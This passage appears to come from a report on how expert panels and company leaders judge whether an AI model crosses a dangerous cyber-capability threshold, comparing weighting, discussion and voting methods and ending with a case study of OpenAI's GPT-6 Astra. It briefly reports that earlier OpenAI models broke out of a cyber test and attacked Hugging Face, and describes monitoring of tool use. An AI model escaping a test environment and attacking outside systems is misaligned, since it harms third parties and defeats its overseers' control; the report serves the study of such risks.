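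Calculated in the ordinary way, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. Aspinall reduced the ratio to 27 to 1 by computing the calibration scores as if there had been only a third as many seed questions. Without such a reduction, one expert can receive all the weight. The Delft collection includes a follow-up panel on Montserrat, with 77 experts and five seed questions, where the fully optimised weights went entirely to one person.

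Softening the weights made the method more acceptable to the people who had to rely on it. It also kept more of the extreme views in the pool, which widened the combined ranges. Aspinall regards the extra width as a conservative picture of what the scientists didn't know. Softening is a judgement call that can change the result, so organisers should decide on it before they see the target answers.

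The method also let local technicians, whose views a traditional hierarchy would probably have ignored, earn as much influence as visiting professors. Experts gave their estimates semi-confidentially, which made it easier to be frank about life-and-death matters. Both benefits would apply at a company where a junior tester has spent more time with the model than anyone senior.

Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, compared 110 of the panel's estimated probabilities with what happened. Of the 75 that concerned events that could kill people, 83% beat an uninformed baseline forecast on a version of the Brier score. This is good evidence that the panel knew something, but no evidence that weighting the experts improved the forecasts, since a plain average of the same experts might have done just as well against that baseline.

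The effect on decisions is harder to trace. In June 1997, a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. Aspinall and Wadge report that the volcano had killed no one else by the time they wrote, and they believe access restrictions probably prevented some deaths. But they concede that few if any changes to the zone boundaries can be linked directly to their scientific committee's advice. The observatory gave the day-to-day guidance, and officials never formally told the committee why they moved a boundary.

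### Performance weights against equal weights

The Delft collection allows a more direct comparison. For each of the 45 panels, Cooke and Goossens scored the combined answers on the seed questions by multiplying their calibration by their information. Performance weights beat both equal weights and the best single expert in 27 panels. In another 15, performance weighting gave all the weight to the best expert. Equal weights came first in one panel, and the best expert alone beat both pools in the remaining two. The equal-weight pool was usually calibrated well enough, but its calibration score was 0.05 or lower in seven panels.

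An obvious weakness of these results is that the analysts chose the weights using the same seed questions on which they then measured success. Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. As Colson and Cooke recount, he left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and tested the new pool on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage for performance weights when they looked at 28 studies, but no significant difference when they looked at 40.

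Cooke replied that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 chance of landing heads and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their pool gives tails a probability of 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail and uses the remaining tosses to predict it, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pool gives tails a probability of only 0.32. The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head. Over ten tosses, the reweighted pool looks about 100 times worse than the original. The bias is real, but the coin example doesn't show how large it was in Clemen's 14 studies.

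In later tests, researchers held back several questions at once. Cooke took 13 panels with at least 16 seed questions each, split the questions in half, and tested the weights from each half on the other. Eggstaff and colleagues tested every possible split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20% in 33 newer studies, which each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions.

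| Test | Questions held back | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 26 of 33 |

If the two methods were equally good, 26 or more wins out of 33 would happen about one time in a thousand. People close to the method, including its inventor, Cooke, ran most of these tests, so a test by sceptics would be useful. Still, performance weights probably have an advantage on this measure.

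The size and source of the advantage matter more for a threshold panel. In the 33 newer studies, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was on average 3.36 times the equal-weight pool's when analysts used the same questions for weighting and testing. On questions held back from the weighting, the ratio fell to 1.44. The performance-weighted pool was less well calibrated there, with about three-quarters of the equal-weight pool's calibration score. Its combined score was still higher because it was about twice as informative, meaning that its ranges were narrower.

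Colson and Cooke think this trade is worthwhile, because calibration scores vary so much that a drop of a quarter is small, while a doubling of information is large. Eggstaff and colleagues also found that the middle estimate of the performance-weighted pool was closer to the truth in 74% of their predictions. That is a strong argument for performance weighting when someone needs a best guess. But a developer worried about missing a threshold crossing cares most about the upper end of the range, where the model is much more capable than most experts expected. For that developer, a narrower and slightly less reliable range could be worse, even if its middle estimate is better.

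The benefit also depends on whether the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. On held-back questions, performance weights scored 1.54 times as high as equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, but only 1.14 times as high when it was below. In one study, on San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights for every way of dividing up the questions. Colson and Cooke suggest testing the weights on held-back questions in each new study and going back to equal weights if performance weights do better only on the questions used to set them. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the resulting pool is well calibrated.

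### Seed questions for a cyber panel

The method has rarely been used in information security. *SEJ applications* (2022), a list of studies that used structured expert judgement, has one entry under information security and 31 under natural hazards. Ryan, Mazzuchi and colleagues, including Cooke, introduced it to the field in *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (2012). The Delft collection also contains an information security panel, with 13 experts and ten seed questions. Performance weights raised the panel's information score from 1.01 to 1.72 and lowered its calibration score slightly, from 0.80 to 0.71, the same pattern as in the larger tests.

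*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a cyberattack into steps and asks experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity. It then relies on structured discussion to improve the estimates. Adding seed questions to such a study would take extra work, but experts could answer them in the same format.

Writing good questions is harder. Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that performance on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field, so the test can't rely on such questions. In one of their own failures, a panel on space debris had to estimate how many tracked fragments entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers fluctuated, so the test measured little that mattered.

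A question should also ask for a quantity. It takes many yes-or-no questions, such as "Will this model solve this challenge?", to learn whether an expert's probabilities are any good. An expert can answer "How many of these 40 challenges will the model solve?" directly in the three-figure format. The table gives four invented examples.

| Seed question | Source of the true answer | Main weakness |
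|---|---|---|
| How many of 40 unpublished challenges will a named model solve in five attempts each? | The organisers run the model afterwards | Favours people who follow AI benchmarks |
| How many hours did a skilled team need to take over a given test network? | Records of the exercise | Tests knowledge of human attackers only |
| How many of 50 novices completed an attack task with a model's help? | A finished but unpublished trial | Such trials are rare and expensive |
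| In how many of 100 recent break-ins did the attacker use a zero-day? | A security firm's case files | Past attackers had weaker tools |

The experts must not already know the answers to the test questions. This is hard to ensure when the panel mixes outsiders with the developer's staff, who may have seen unpublished scores, so organisers may need separate questions for each group.

Asking all ten questions about one model would also be a mistake, because the calibration score assumes that the true answers are independent. Suppose an expert's range contains the truth on all ten questions, but every true answer is above her middle figure. Her calibration score is 0.001, close to a total failure. That score is fair if the questions cover ten different models and tasks, because she has shown a habit of underestimating AI. But if they all concern one model that was stronger than anyone expected,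 the formula has counted one moderate error ten times. Something similar may have happened in a Delft panel on airborne particles, where 13 of the 14 true answers fell above the equal-weight pool's middle figure, giving that pool a calibration score of 0.001.

### Obstacles in the cyber case

A small panel doesn't rule out performance weights, since several Delft panels had only four experts. But Murray and colleagues describe a shortage of people who know both AI and a particular field of risk, and performance weights make a small group effectively smaller. If only one expert passes the cut-off, the company is relying on that person's opinion alone. Cooke and Goossens respond that experts with zero weight still have value, because their knowledge is already present in the answers of those who keep their weight. That may be true of engineers who estimate how often a crane fails, but it is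 much less convincing when one person on a cyber panel has noticed something the others missed.

Because of the shortage, Murray and colleagues have explored using language models as extra estimators, after checking their answers against human experts' answers. A language model can answer hundreds of seed questions, whereas Cooke and Goossens find that people tire after two hours. The organisers would have to be sure that the answers weren't in the model's training data.

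Rapid change in AI is a more serious problem. Models' scores on hacking tests can climb so fast that an expert with an excellent record on one summer's models might be badly wrong by winter. On Montserrat, the team could reuse seed questions for years because the relevant facts about volcanoes hardly changed. A cyber panel would need new questions every few months, and they would have to be hard enough to tell the experts apart. If a model solves nearly all of the 40 challenges, every expert will predict 38 to 40 and score about the same.

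The most serious problem is that skill on the test may not carry over to the real question. An engineer who builds AI agents may be the best at predicting benchmark scores, while an investigator of real break-ins has a better sense of what stops attackers in practice. If most seed questions are about benchmarks, the engineer gets most of the weight, even on questions the investigator understands better, so whoever writes the test can influence the verdict without changing anyone's estimate.

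A partial remedy is to score the experts separately on each topic. Analysts did this in a Delft study of gas pipelines by dividing both the panel and the seed questions into corrosion and environmental groups. A cyber panel could have one set of weights for what the model can do in a test and another for how much that would help an attacker. Cooke's method also has a version in which the weights vary by question, so an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar question counts for less on that question. This version works only if experts recognise the limits of their knowledge.

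The time required is easier to deal with. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and most of the Delft studies took one to three person-months. A developer that starts testing experts only when a model is ready for release won't have that long. But experts can be tested without the new model, so a company or government institute could maintain a pool of them and score them on fresh questions every few months. It could also set a limit in advance on the ratio between the highest and lowest weights, as Aspinall did, and report the equal-weight average next to the weighted one.

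Even a well-designed test can help only with questions that have a true answer. When experts disagree about what a word such as "novel" means in a threshold, a good score on seed questions doesn't qualify one of them to decide the meaning for the others.

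## Expert panels that discuss before reaching a verdict

Discussion can quickly resolve some disagreements. For example, two experts may give different probabilities only because they interpret "human intervention" differently. They would discover this in a short conversation and could then ask whoever wrote the threshold which interpretation to use.

Discussion also lets experts combine their evidence. If two experts have each shown that a model meets a different half of a threshold's requirements, sharing their evidence should raise both their estimates, which averaging their separate answers cannot do. Asking a lone expert why she estimates 0.90 is also the quickest way to learn her reasons.

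Misreading a question can throw an expert's estimate far off, and discussion can correct the error. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked people with varying expertise to predict measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. One question was how many coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would count per two-minute tow. Reef scientists treat 0.22 per tow as the start of an outbreak. After discussion, two participants' estimates moved more than 20 starfish per tow closer to the truth, and the researchers attributed most changes of that kind to clearing up ambiguous wording.

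Discussion also has drawbacks. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, warned that the person who talks most tends to sway the group, although how much someone talks has little to do with their knowledge. People also drift into irrelevant matters and feel pressure to conform. On a company's internal panel, the person who talks most may be a manager who has a launch date to meet.

### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method

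Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised the *Delphi method* in the 1950s to get the benefits of a group without holding a meeting. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and each answers alone. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, usually the median and the range that holds the middle half of the answers. Experts outside that range explain their answers in writing, and everyone answers again. On the invented panel (0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90), the middle half runs from 0.10 to 0.20, so the experts at 0.05 and 0.90 would have to give reasons. When the answers stop changing, the facilitator averages them.

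*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) recommends using five to 20 experts from different specialities and running about three rounds. It also recommends that all experts explain their answers in writing, because people who give the same number may have different reasons for it. It warns against adding rounds to force a consensus when experts disagree for fundamental reasons.

Experts who communicate only through anonymous notes are slow to discover that they understand a word differently. The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) therefore lets them talk. Each expert first studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest one and a best estimate, in that order, so that the best estimate doesn't anchor the other two. The experts then see one another's figures and discuss them, in a room or online, with a facilitator.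 Afterwards each privately gives a second estimate. The organisers combine these mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. Murray and colleagues chose this protocol for their models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* applied it with 33 participants to military uses of AI and human enhancement.

The *Sheffield method*, or SHELF, asks experts to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing all their judgements and hearing the debate. They first judge alone, then compare their judgements and discuss them with a facilitator. The expert at 0.90 can keep her view, as long as she accepts that such an observer, impressed by her argument but unable to check it, might reasonably say 0.40. This partly answers the complaint that an average is a number nobody believes, because the whole group has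 endorsed the figure as a fair reading of the debate. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) note in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that later versions of the method fall back on an average if the group can't agree.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Sheffield |
|---|---|---|---|
| How experts exchange views | Written summaries from a facilitator | Open discussion | Open discussion |
| Final estimates | Private, from each expert | Private, from each expert | One, from the group |
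| Final figure | Mean or median | Average, equal or weighted | What an impartial observer would believe |
| Main risk | Misunderstandings survive | Strong talkers sway others | The group settles on a figure to end the meeting |

### Whether discussion improves accuracy

Rowe and Wright's tally of past studies favours Delphi. In 12 studies, the average of a Delphi panel's final answers beat the average answer of people who hadn't interacted. It lost in two studies and tied in two. Delphi also beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

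Only five of the 12 studies that favored Delphi found significant gains. The other seven found gains that were too small to be significant or appeared only under some conditions. In one of those seven, Delphi helped people predict when an event would happen but not whether it would, which matters here because a panel must judge whether a model crosses the threshold. In another, staff from a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on other questions. Many Delphi studies used students, so the tally may understate how much experts gain.

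How much a panel gains from discussion depends heavily on what the experts share. In an experiment, Rowe and Wright compared people who simply answered again, people who first saw the group's averages, and people who first saw other participants' reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their answers less than the other two groups, but only their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. A panel that circulates only its median therefore leaves out the experts' reasons, which are the most useful thing to share.

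Much of the evidence on IDEA comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, analysed 150 participants who worked in groups of about ten and answered 155 questions between them over four years. Most participants had better Brier scores after discussion than before. Those who commented more and shared more sources also scored better, though this may be because diligent people do both. The study had no control group of people who answered twice without talking, so some of the gain could come from thinking about the questions again.

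The reef study tested discussion with participants who included specialists. It began with 76 people in eight groups, and 58 stayed for the second round. Of the 44 who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate and eight became less accurate. Six of the eight groups also improved, but only slightly. The groups' ranges were meant to contain 80% of the true answers. They contained 69% before discussion and 77% after it, without becoming wider on average. For a developer worried about underestimating a strong model, the better ranges may be more useful than the small gain in best estimates.

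It is unclear whether open discussion works better or worse than written feedback. Dalkey had two groups of five answer 20 factual questions, half by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer 13 times and discussion seven times, a difference that could be chance. In a second experiment, people met in small groups after a Delphi round. The group's median became more accurate on nine questions and less accurate on eight. Dalkey concluded that discussion harms estimates more often than it helps, but results this close are weak evidence. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, a 1999 review, found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures. Hanea, Hemming and Nane know of only one study that scored the accuracy of the Sheffield method, and it had three experts.

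IDEA is probably the better choice for a threshold panel. So much of the disagreement is about wording that experts need to question each other directly, and making second estimates privately gives them some protection against pressure from a manager who has a launch date to meet.

### Agreement without accuracy

The strongest warning about group influence comes from *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), which reports an experiment with 144 people. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, answering each question five times. Between rounds, they saw a summary of their group's answers on a third of the questions, every individual answer on another third, and no one else's answers on the rest.

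Lorenz and colleagues found that the answers moved closer together without the group becoming more accurate. The correct answer ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and people grew more confident although they had no better reason to be.

In an invented example, five experts estimate how many of 100 hardened systems a model could break into. Their first estimates are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60. After seeing each other's figures, they revise them to 22, 26, 32, 36 and 44. The mean is 32 both times. If the true number is 55, the mean is equally wrong both times, but the range of the first estimates includes 55, while the highest revised estimate is 44. A company that read only the revised estimates would think the experts had nearly settled the question.

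Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that Lorenz and colleagues' participants did badly because they saw numbers but no reasons. They gave students 16 questions, such as what share of American land Texas occupies. Some students answered twice alone. The others answered, chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and answered again. Individuals who chatted became significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, and those who worked alone on none. The spread of answers also fell on at least 13 questions.

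These results conflict less than they seem to, because Lorenz and colleagues were concerned with the group's error and Gürçay and colleagues mainly scored individuals. Experts' average squared error includes the variance of their answers, so it falls when their answers move closer together, even if the mean stays the same. In the invented case, the average squared error falls from 825 to 588, but the error of the panel's combined estimate doesn't change. Part of the gain among the students and in the IDEA tournament may have come about in this way. The reef study is better evidence for a company that will act on the combined figure, because the groups' averages improved in that study.

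If most of the panel begins with the same bias, discussion can pull the others towards it. The group can then appear to agree while being far from the truth, as *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out. *Delphi Critique* accuses many Delphi studies of producing "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

Organisers can guard against false agreement by keeping the first-round estimates and giving them to whoever makes the decision. In Dalkey's experiments, groups whose first answers were more spread out tended to make larger errors, so a wide initial spread is a useful warning. A panel whose estimates start between 0.05 and 0.90 and end between 0.10 and 0.20 should also be able to say which argument persuaded the expert at 0.90, since the panel has lost information if she moved only because she was alone.

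### Language models as the panel

A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three or four months, which is too slow for most model releases. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tried replacing the people with language models. Each panel had five members, all running on the same model but told to answer as different specialists, such as a malware analyst, a threat intelligence analyst or a compliance officer. Each member gave an estimate and a reason. Another model summarised these without names, and the members answered again. The paper's experiments cost about $530 in total.

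Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on three public cyber benchmarks. They hid one AI agent's score and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores and a description of each. With the two strongest models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The typical error was about five percentage points, against 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average score. Without the agents' names and descriptions, the correlation on one benchmark, Cybench, fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The models don't seem to have relied on memorized scores, since they did much worse when asked to recall the Cybench scores without context.

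These figures come from a single round of estimates, so they show that the models estimate well but not that discussion helps. The task was also easier than a threshold determination. On the benchmark CyberGym, the panel's largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A company deciding whether its newest model crosses a threshold usually faces the same situation.

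Lorenz and Fritz then ran the full two-round procedure on questions that human experts had already answered. In a study of how AI would help people write malware, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from those of one human group by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. In a study of ransomware, the models tracked human medians well for probabilities but not for counts. The median human estimate of how many groups would be carrying out ransomware attacks if they had the most capable AI was 30, compared with 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1. In a third study, on melting ice sheets, both models' estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human figure.

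One ransomware question shows the danger of group influence. The briefing gave an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and said that 30% of victims pay. The question was meant to cover only those who pay, but its wording was ambiguous. On each model's panel, four of the five members multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. The one member of the Claude panel that started from the right figure estimated $575,000. After receiving a summary that described one expert as notably higher than the rest, it lowered its estimate to $275,000, saying the original was an outlier. The one member of the GPT-5.1 panel that started from the right figure kept its estimate and explained how the others had probably misread the question. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten members started within 6% of $550,000.

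A second round can make a panel's judgment worse when most members share a misreading, and a clearer question can help more than further deliberation. The researchers were able to find the fault because they had a written record, which is an advantage over a meeting without minutes.

Such a panel also has less variety than its mix of specialists suggests. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the summary, while the same persona on the two different models differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five, and a company that wants a second opinion should use a second model. The panels' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true benchmark score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz advise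 treating the first-round spread and the gap between models as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

For now, AI models are probably most useful for rehearsing the panel. A developer could put its questions to several models in an afternoon, use their written reasons to find the ambiguous questions, and fix those before the human experts meet. It is awkward to ask a company's own model to help judge whether its successor is dangerous, but using models from several developers would reduce this problem.

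### Voting on the parts or on the whole

Many panels will vote after the discussion, and a logical problem can then arise even if every expert is careful and honest. Suppose a threshold modelled on OpenAI's top tier has three parts. The model must produce exploits of all severities, succeed against many hardened systems, and do so without human intervention. Five new experts vote as follows.

| Expert | All severities | Many hardened systems | No human intervention | Threshold crossed |
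|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| E | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Panel | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 to 2 | Yes, 4 to 1 | No, 5 to 0 |

A majority accepts each part, so a panel that votes on the parts must find that the model has crossed the threshold, even though all five experts believe it hasn't. Each expert's view is consistent, but they have different reasons for saying no.

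Legal scholars had noticed the same pattern in courts with several judges. In 2002 the political theorists Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They considered rules that accept any consistent views the experts may hold, count all experts equally, and decide each statement by the same method, using only the votes on that statement. No such rule can always give a complete and consistent set of verdicts when the statements include two claims and the claim that both are true.

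An example with three experts and a two-part threshold shows why. One expert accepts both parts, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each part then has two votes out of three, and so does the statement "the two parts do not both hold". A rule of the kind List and Pettit describe must treat these three statements alike, because they have the same number of votes. If it accepts all three, the panel contradicts itself by saying that each part holds and that they don't both hold. If it rejects all three, the panel contradicts itself by saying that neither part holds and that both do.

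Each way of resolving this conflict has a drawback. A panel can vote on the parts and deduce the verdict from them, but it may then announce a finding that all its members reject. It can vote only on the whole, but then it may be unable to explain its answer. The five experts above would unanimously say no, even though, for each part, a majority would say the model passed it. The panel could also require a larger majority for every statement, but this would leave some statements undecided.

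The choice affects how many errors the panel makes. Suppose each of five experts is right about each of the three parts 70% of the time, and their errors are all independent.

| | Vote on the parts | Vote on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Panel detects a model that meets all three parts | 59% | 22% |
| Panel wrongly flags a model that meets only two | 11% | 3% |

A panel that votes only on the overall verdict misses most real crossings, because an expert who wrongly doubts any one part of the case votes no. If the panel votes on each part separately, the majority can correct each of these doubts. This raises more false alarms, but a company that considers a missed crossing much worse than a false alarm would usually accept that. The difference between the two methods would be smaller in practice, since experts who read the same file tend to make the same mistakes.

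Voting on the parts works only if together they add up to the threshold. A model might produce exploits of all severities against weak systems, break into many hardened systems with a person's help, and work alone only on easy targets. Panellists who read the parts loosely could judge each one true, even though the model has never done all three things at once. Organisers should therefore word each part so that it builds on the one before, and end by asking whether the model does all of this without human intervention.

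Asking for probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each expert in the first table gives 0.90 to the parts she accepts and 0.10 to the part she rejects, and treats the parts as independent. Each then puts the chance of a crossing at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.08, so the average is also 0.08. But if the organisers average the answers for each part first, they get 0.58, 0.58 and 0.74, which multiply to 0.25. From the same answers, a company with an action cut-off of 0.15 would release the model under the first method and restrict it under the second.

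The panel therefore has to choose its procedure before anyone knows how the experts will vote. Once the panel has seen the first table, choosing the procedure decides the verdict, and the chair can present either procedure as the natural one. Choosing early doesn't rule out strategic voting. If the panel votes on the parts, expert A can see that the result will go against her overall view, and she can reverse it alone by also voting no on hardened systems. Asking for a written reason with each vote makes this harder, because she would have to argue against evidence she had accepted in the discussion.

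## Company leaders deciding on expert advice: the case of GPT-6 Astra

At OpenAI, experts advise a senior person, who considers their advice along with everything else, makes the decision and is accountable for the result. This differs from averages, performance weights and votes, which turn experts' answers into a verdict by a method chosen beforehand.

One reason to prefer leaving the decision to a leader is that a formula can use only the answers the organisers thought to ask for. A leader can ask the fifth expert on the invented panel why she gave 0.90, and can also consider things nobody planned for, such as a fault found in the test network the day before.

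The drawback is that one person then sets both the chance of a crossing and the cut-off for acting on it, without having to state either. If she releases the model, she may have put the chance at 0.05 and the cut-off at 0.10, or the chance at 0.25 and the cut-off at 0.30. Cyber experts could dispute her estimate of the chance, and a board or a regulator might want a say in the cut-off, which is a judgement about acceptable risk. But they can't tell which number to question if all they know is that she released the model.

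### OpenAI's written procedure

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* governed the Astra case. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but its 1 September announcement about Astra still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that in late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

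Under the 2025 text, OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has an *indicative threshold*, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff write up the results for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by specialists or tests by an outside company. The group also considers matters such as how sound the test methods were, so the scores alone don't determine its finding.

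A second report covers the safeguards. The group judges whether they reduce the risk enough and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. Other people then contribute to the decision, as the table shows.

| Who | Part in the decision | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | Give an opinion if the advisory group asks for one | Their opinion is one part of the evidence |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the model and its safeguards, then makes a recommendation | Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms |
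| Chair of the group | Makes any final decision the group needs | Company leaders appoint the chair |
| Chief executive or a delegate | Makes the go or no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk | The board can reverse the decision |
| Board and its safety committee | Review decisions and can demand reports | The framework doesn't require them to approve each release |

The chair therefore settles disagreements within the group, and the framework doesn't require a vote. The group must give reasons for its recommendation but doesn't have to report minority views. If four members thought a model had not crossed a threshold and one thought it had, the chair could side with either. The chief executive could then do the opposite, or could decide without the group, since OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation,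 which is a modest check on both the chair and the chief executive.

Anthropic and Google also rely on judgement. Anthropic calls for a strong overall argument and Google allows subjective analysis, but neither provision settles whose judgement prevails when two assessors disagree. OpenAI's procedure settles this by rank, so it gives no guidance on which assessment is more likely to be right.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

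Astra reached this procedure after other OpenAI models had broken out of a cyber test that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on test results from the previous few days and expert assessments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

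Even so, the preliminary assessment led OpenAI to stop internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. A significant share of that work was still on hold on 18 August, when the company described the measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools. It estimates that, across the models it monitors, monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the work needs.

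In both the assessment and the monitoring, OpenAI takes precautions unless someone can show that there is no danger. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

For a model at the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The April 2025 text contains no such standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that year, criticized the company for not having worked out how to respond to Critical models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update.

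On 7 August, OpenAI continued with the parts of Astra's development that met its new security rules instead of halting everything. It could argue that the instruction to halt did not yet apply, because it had not found that Astra was Critical. But in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes treating models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had reached it. Someone who read the two documents together might have expected a complete halt. In effect, OpenAI used "cannot rule out" as a middle category that triggered many of the precautions for a Critical model but not the strictest, a complete halt. That may have been sensible, but the 2025 framework doesn't define such a category or state what it requires.

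OpenAI then ran more tests. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were already good enough for release. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The formal finding therefore did little to delay the release. The delays came in the weeks before the finding, after the Hugging Face attack and the preliminary assessment of 7 August, while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. For anyone designing a decision procedure, the early judgement matters at least as much as the final one, although experts make it with less evidence and less time.

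Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders it has vetted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on a set of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The company also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

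### OpenAI's tests and Irregular's

The automated tests could not show whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. But OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one.

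OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test. On another new test, based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one. These results show a large improvement, but not whether Astra could defeat complete, fully protected systems.

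OpenAI's own security experts set Astra to work on real, widely used software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. A specialist who works with a model usually keeps it away from dead ends, which would make any success partly the specialist's.

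Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which it did in another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra before its release. Its largest set of tests, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest class.

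| | OpenAI's supervised tests | Irregular's FrontierCyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | A browser, an operating system and perhaps others | 226 challenges, seven of them in the hardest class |
| Successes | Both of the targets that OpenAI describes | 86 challenges, none in the hardest class |
| Fully protected software | Success against the browser's official release and a hardened operating system | No success against fully hardened targets |
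| Internet access | Yes | No |
| Time | 41 hours for the browser, up to 12 for the operating system | OpenAI gives no figure |

Both sets of results can be true because the targets may have differed in difficulty, since OpenAI calls its own targets "hardened" and some of Irregular's "fully hardened" without defining either term. The browser test shows how much hardening can matter. If the experts hadn't noticed the missing protections, they would have recorded a success against a hardened browser 12 hours too early.

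The test conditions also differed. OpenAI ran Astra at very high effort, with web access and up to 64 copies working as assistants. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, and OpenAI's summary doesn't give their time limits. OpenAI regards any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a failure under tighter conditions doesn't contradict a success under looser ones.

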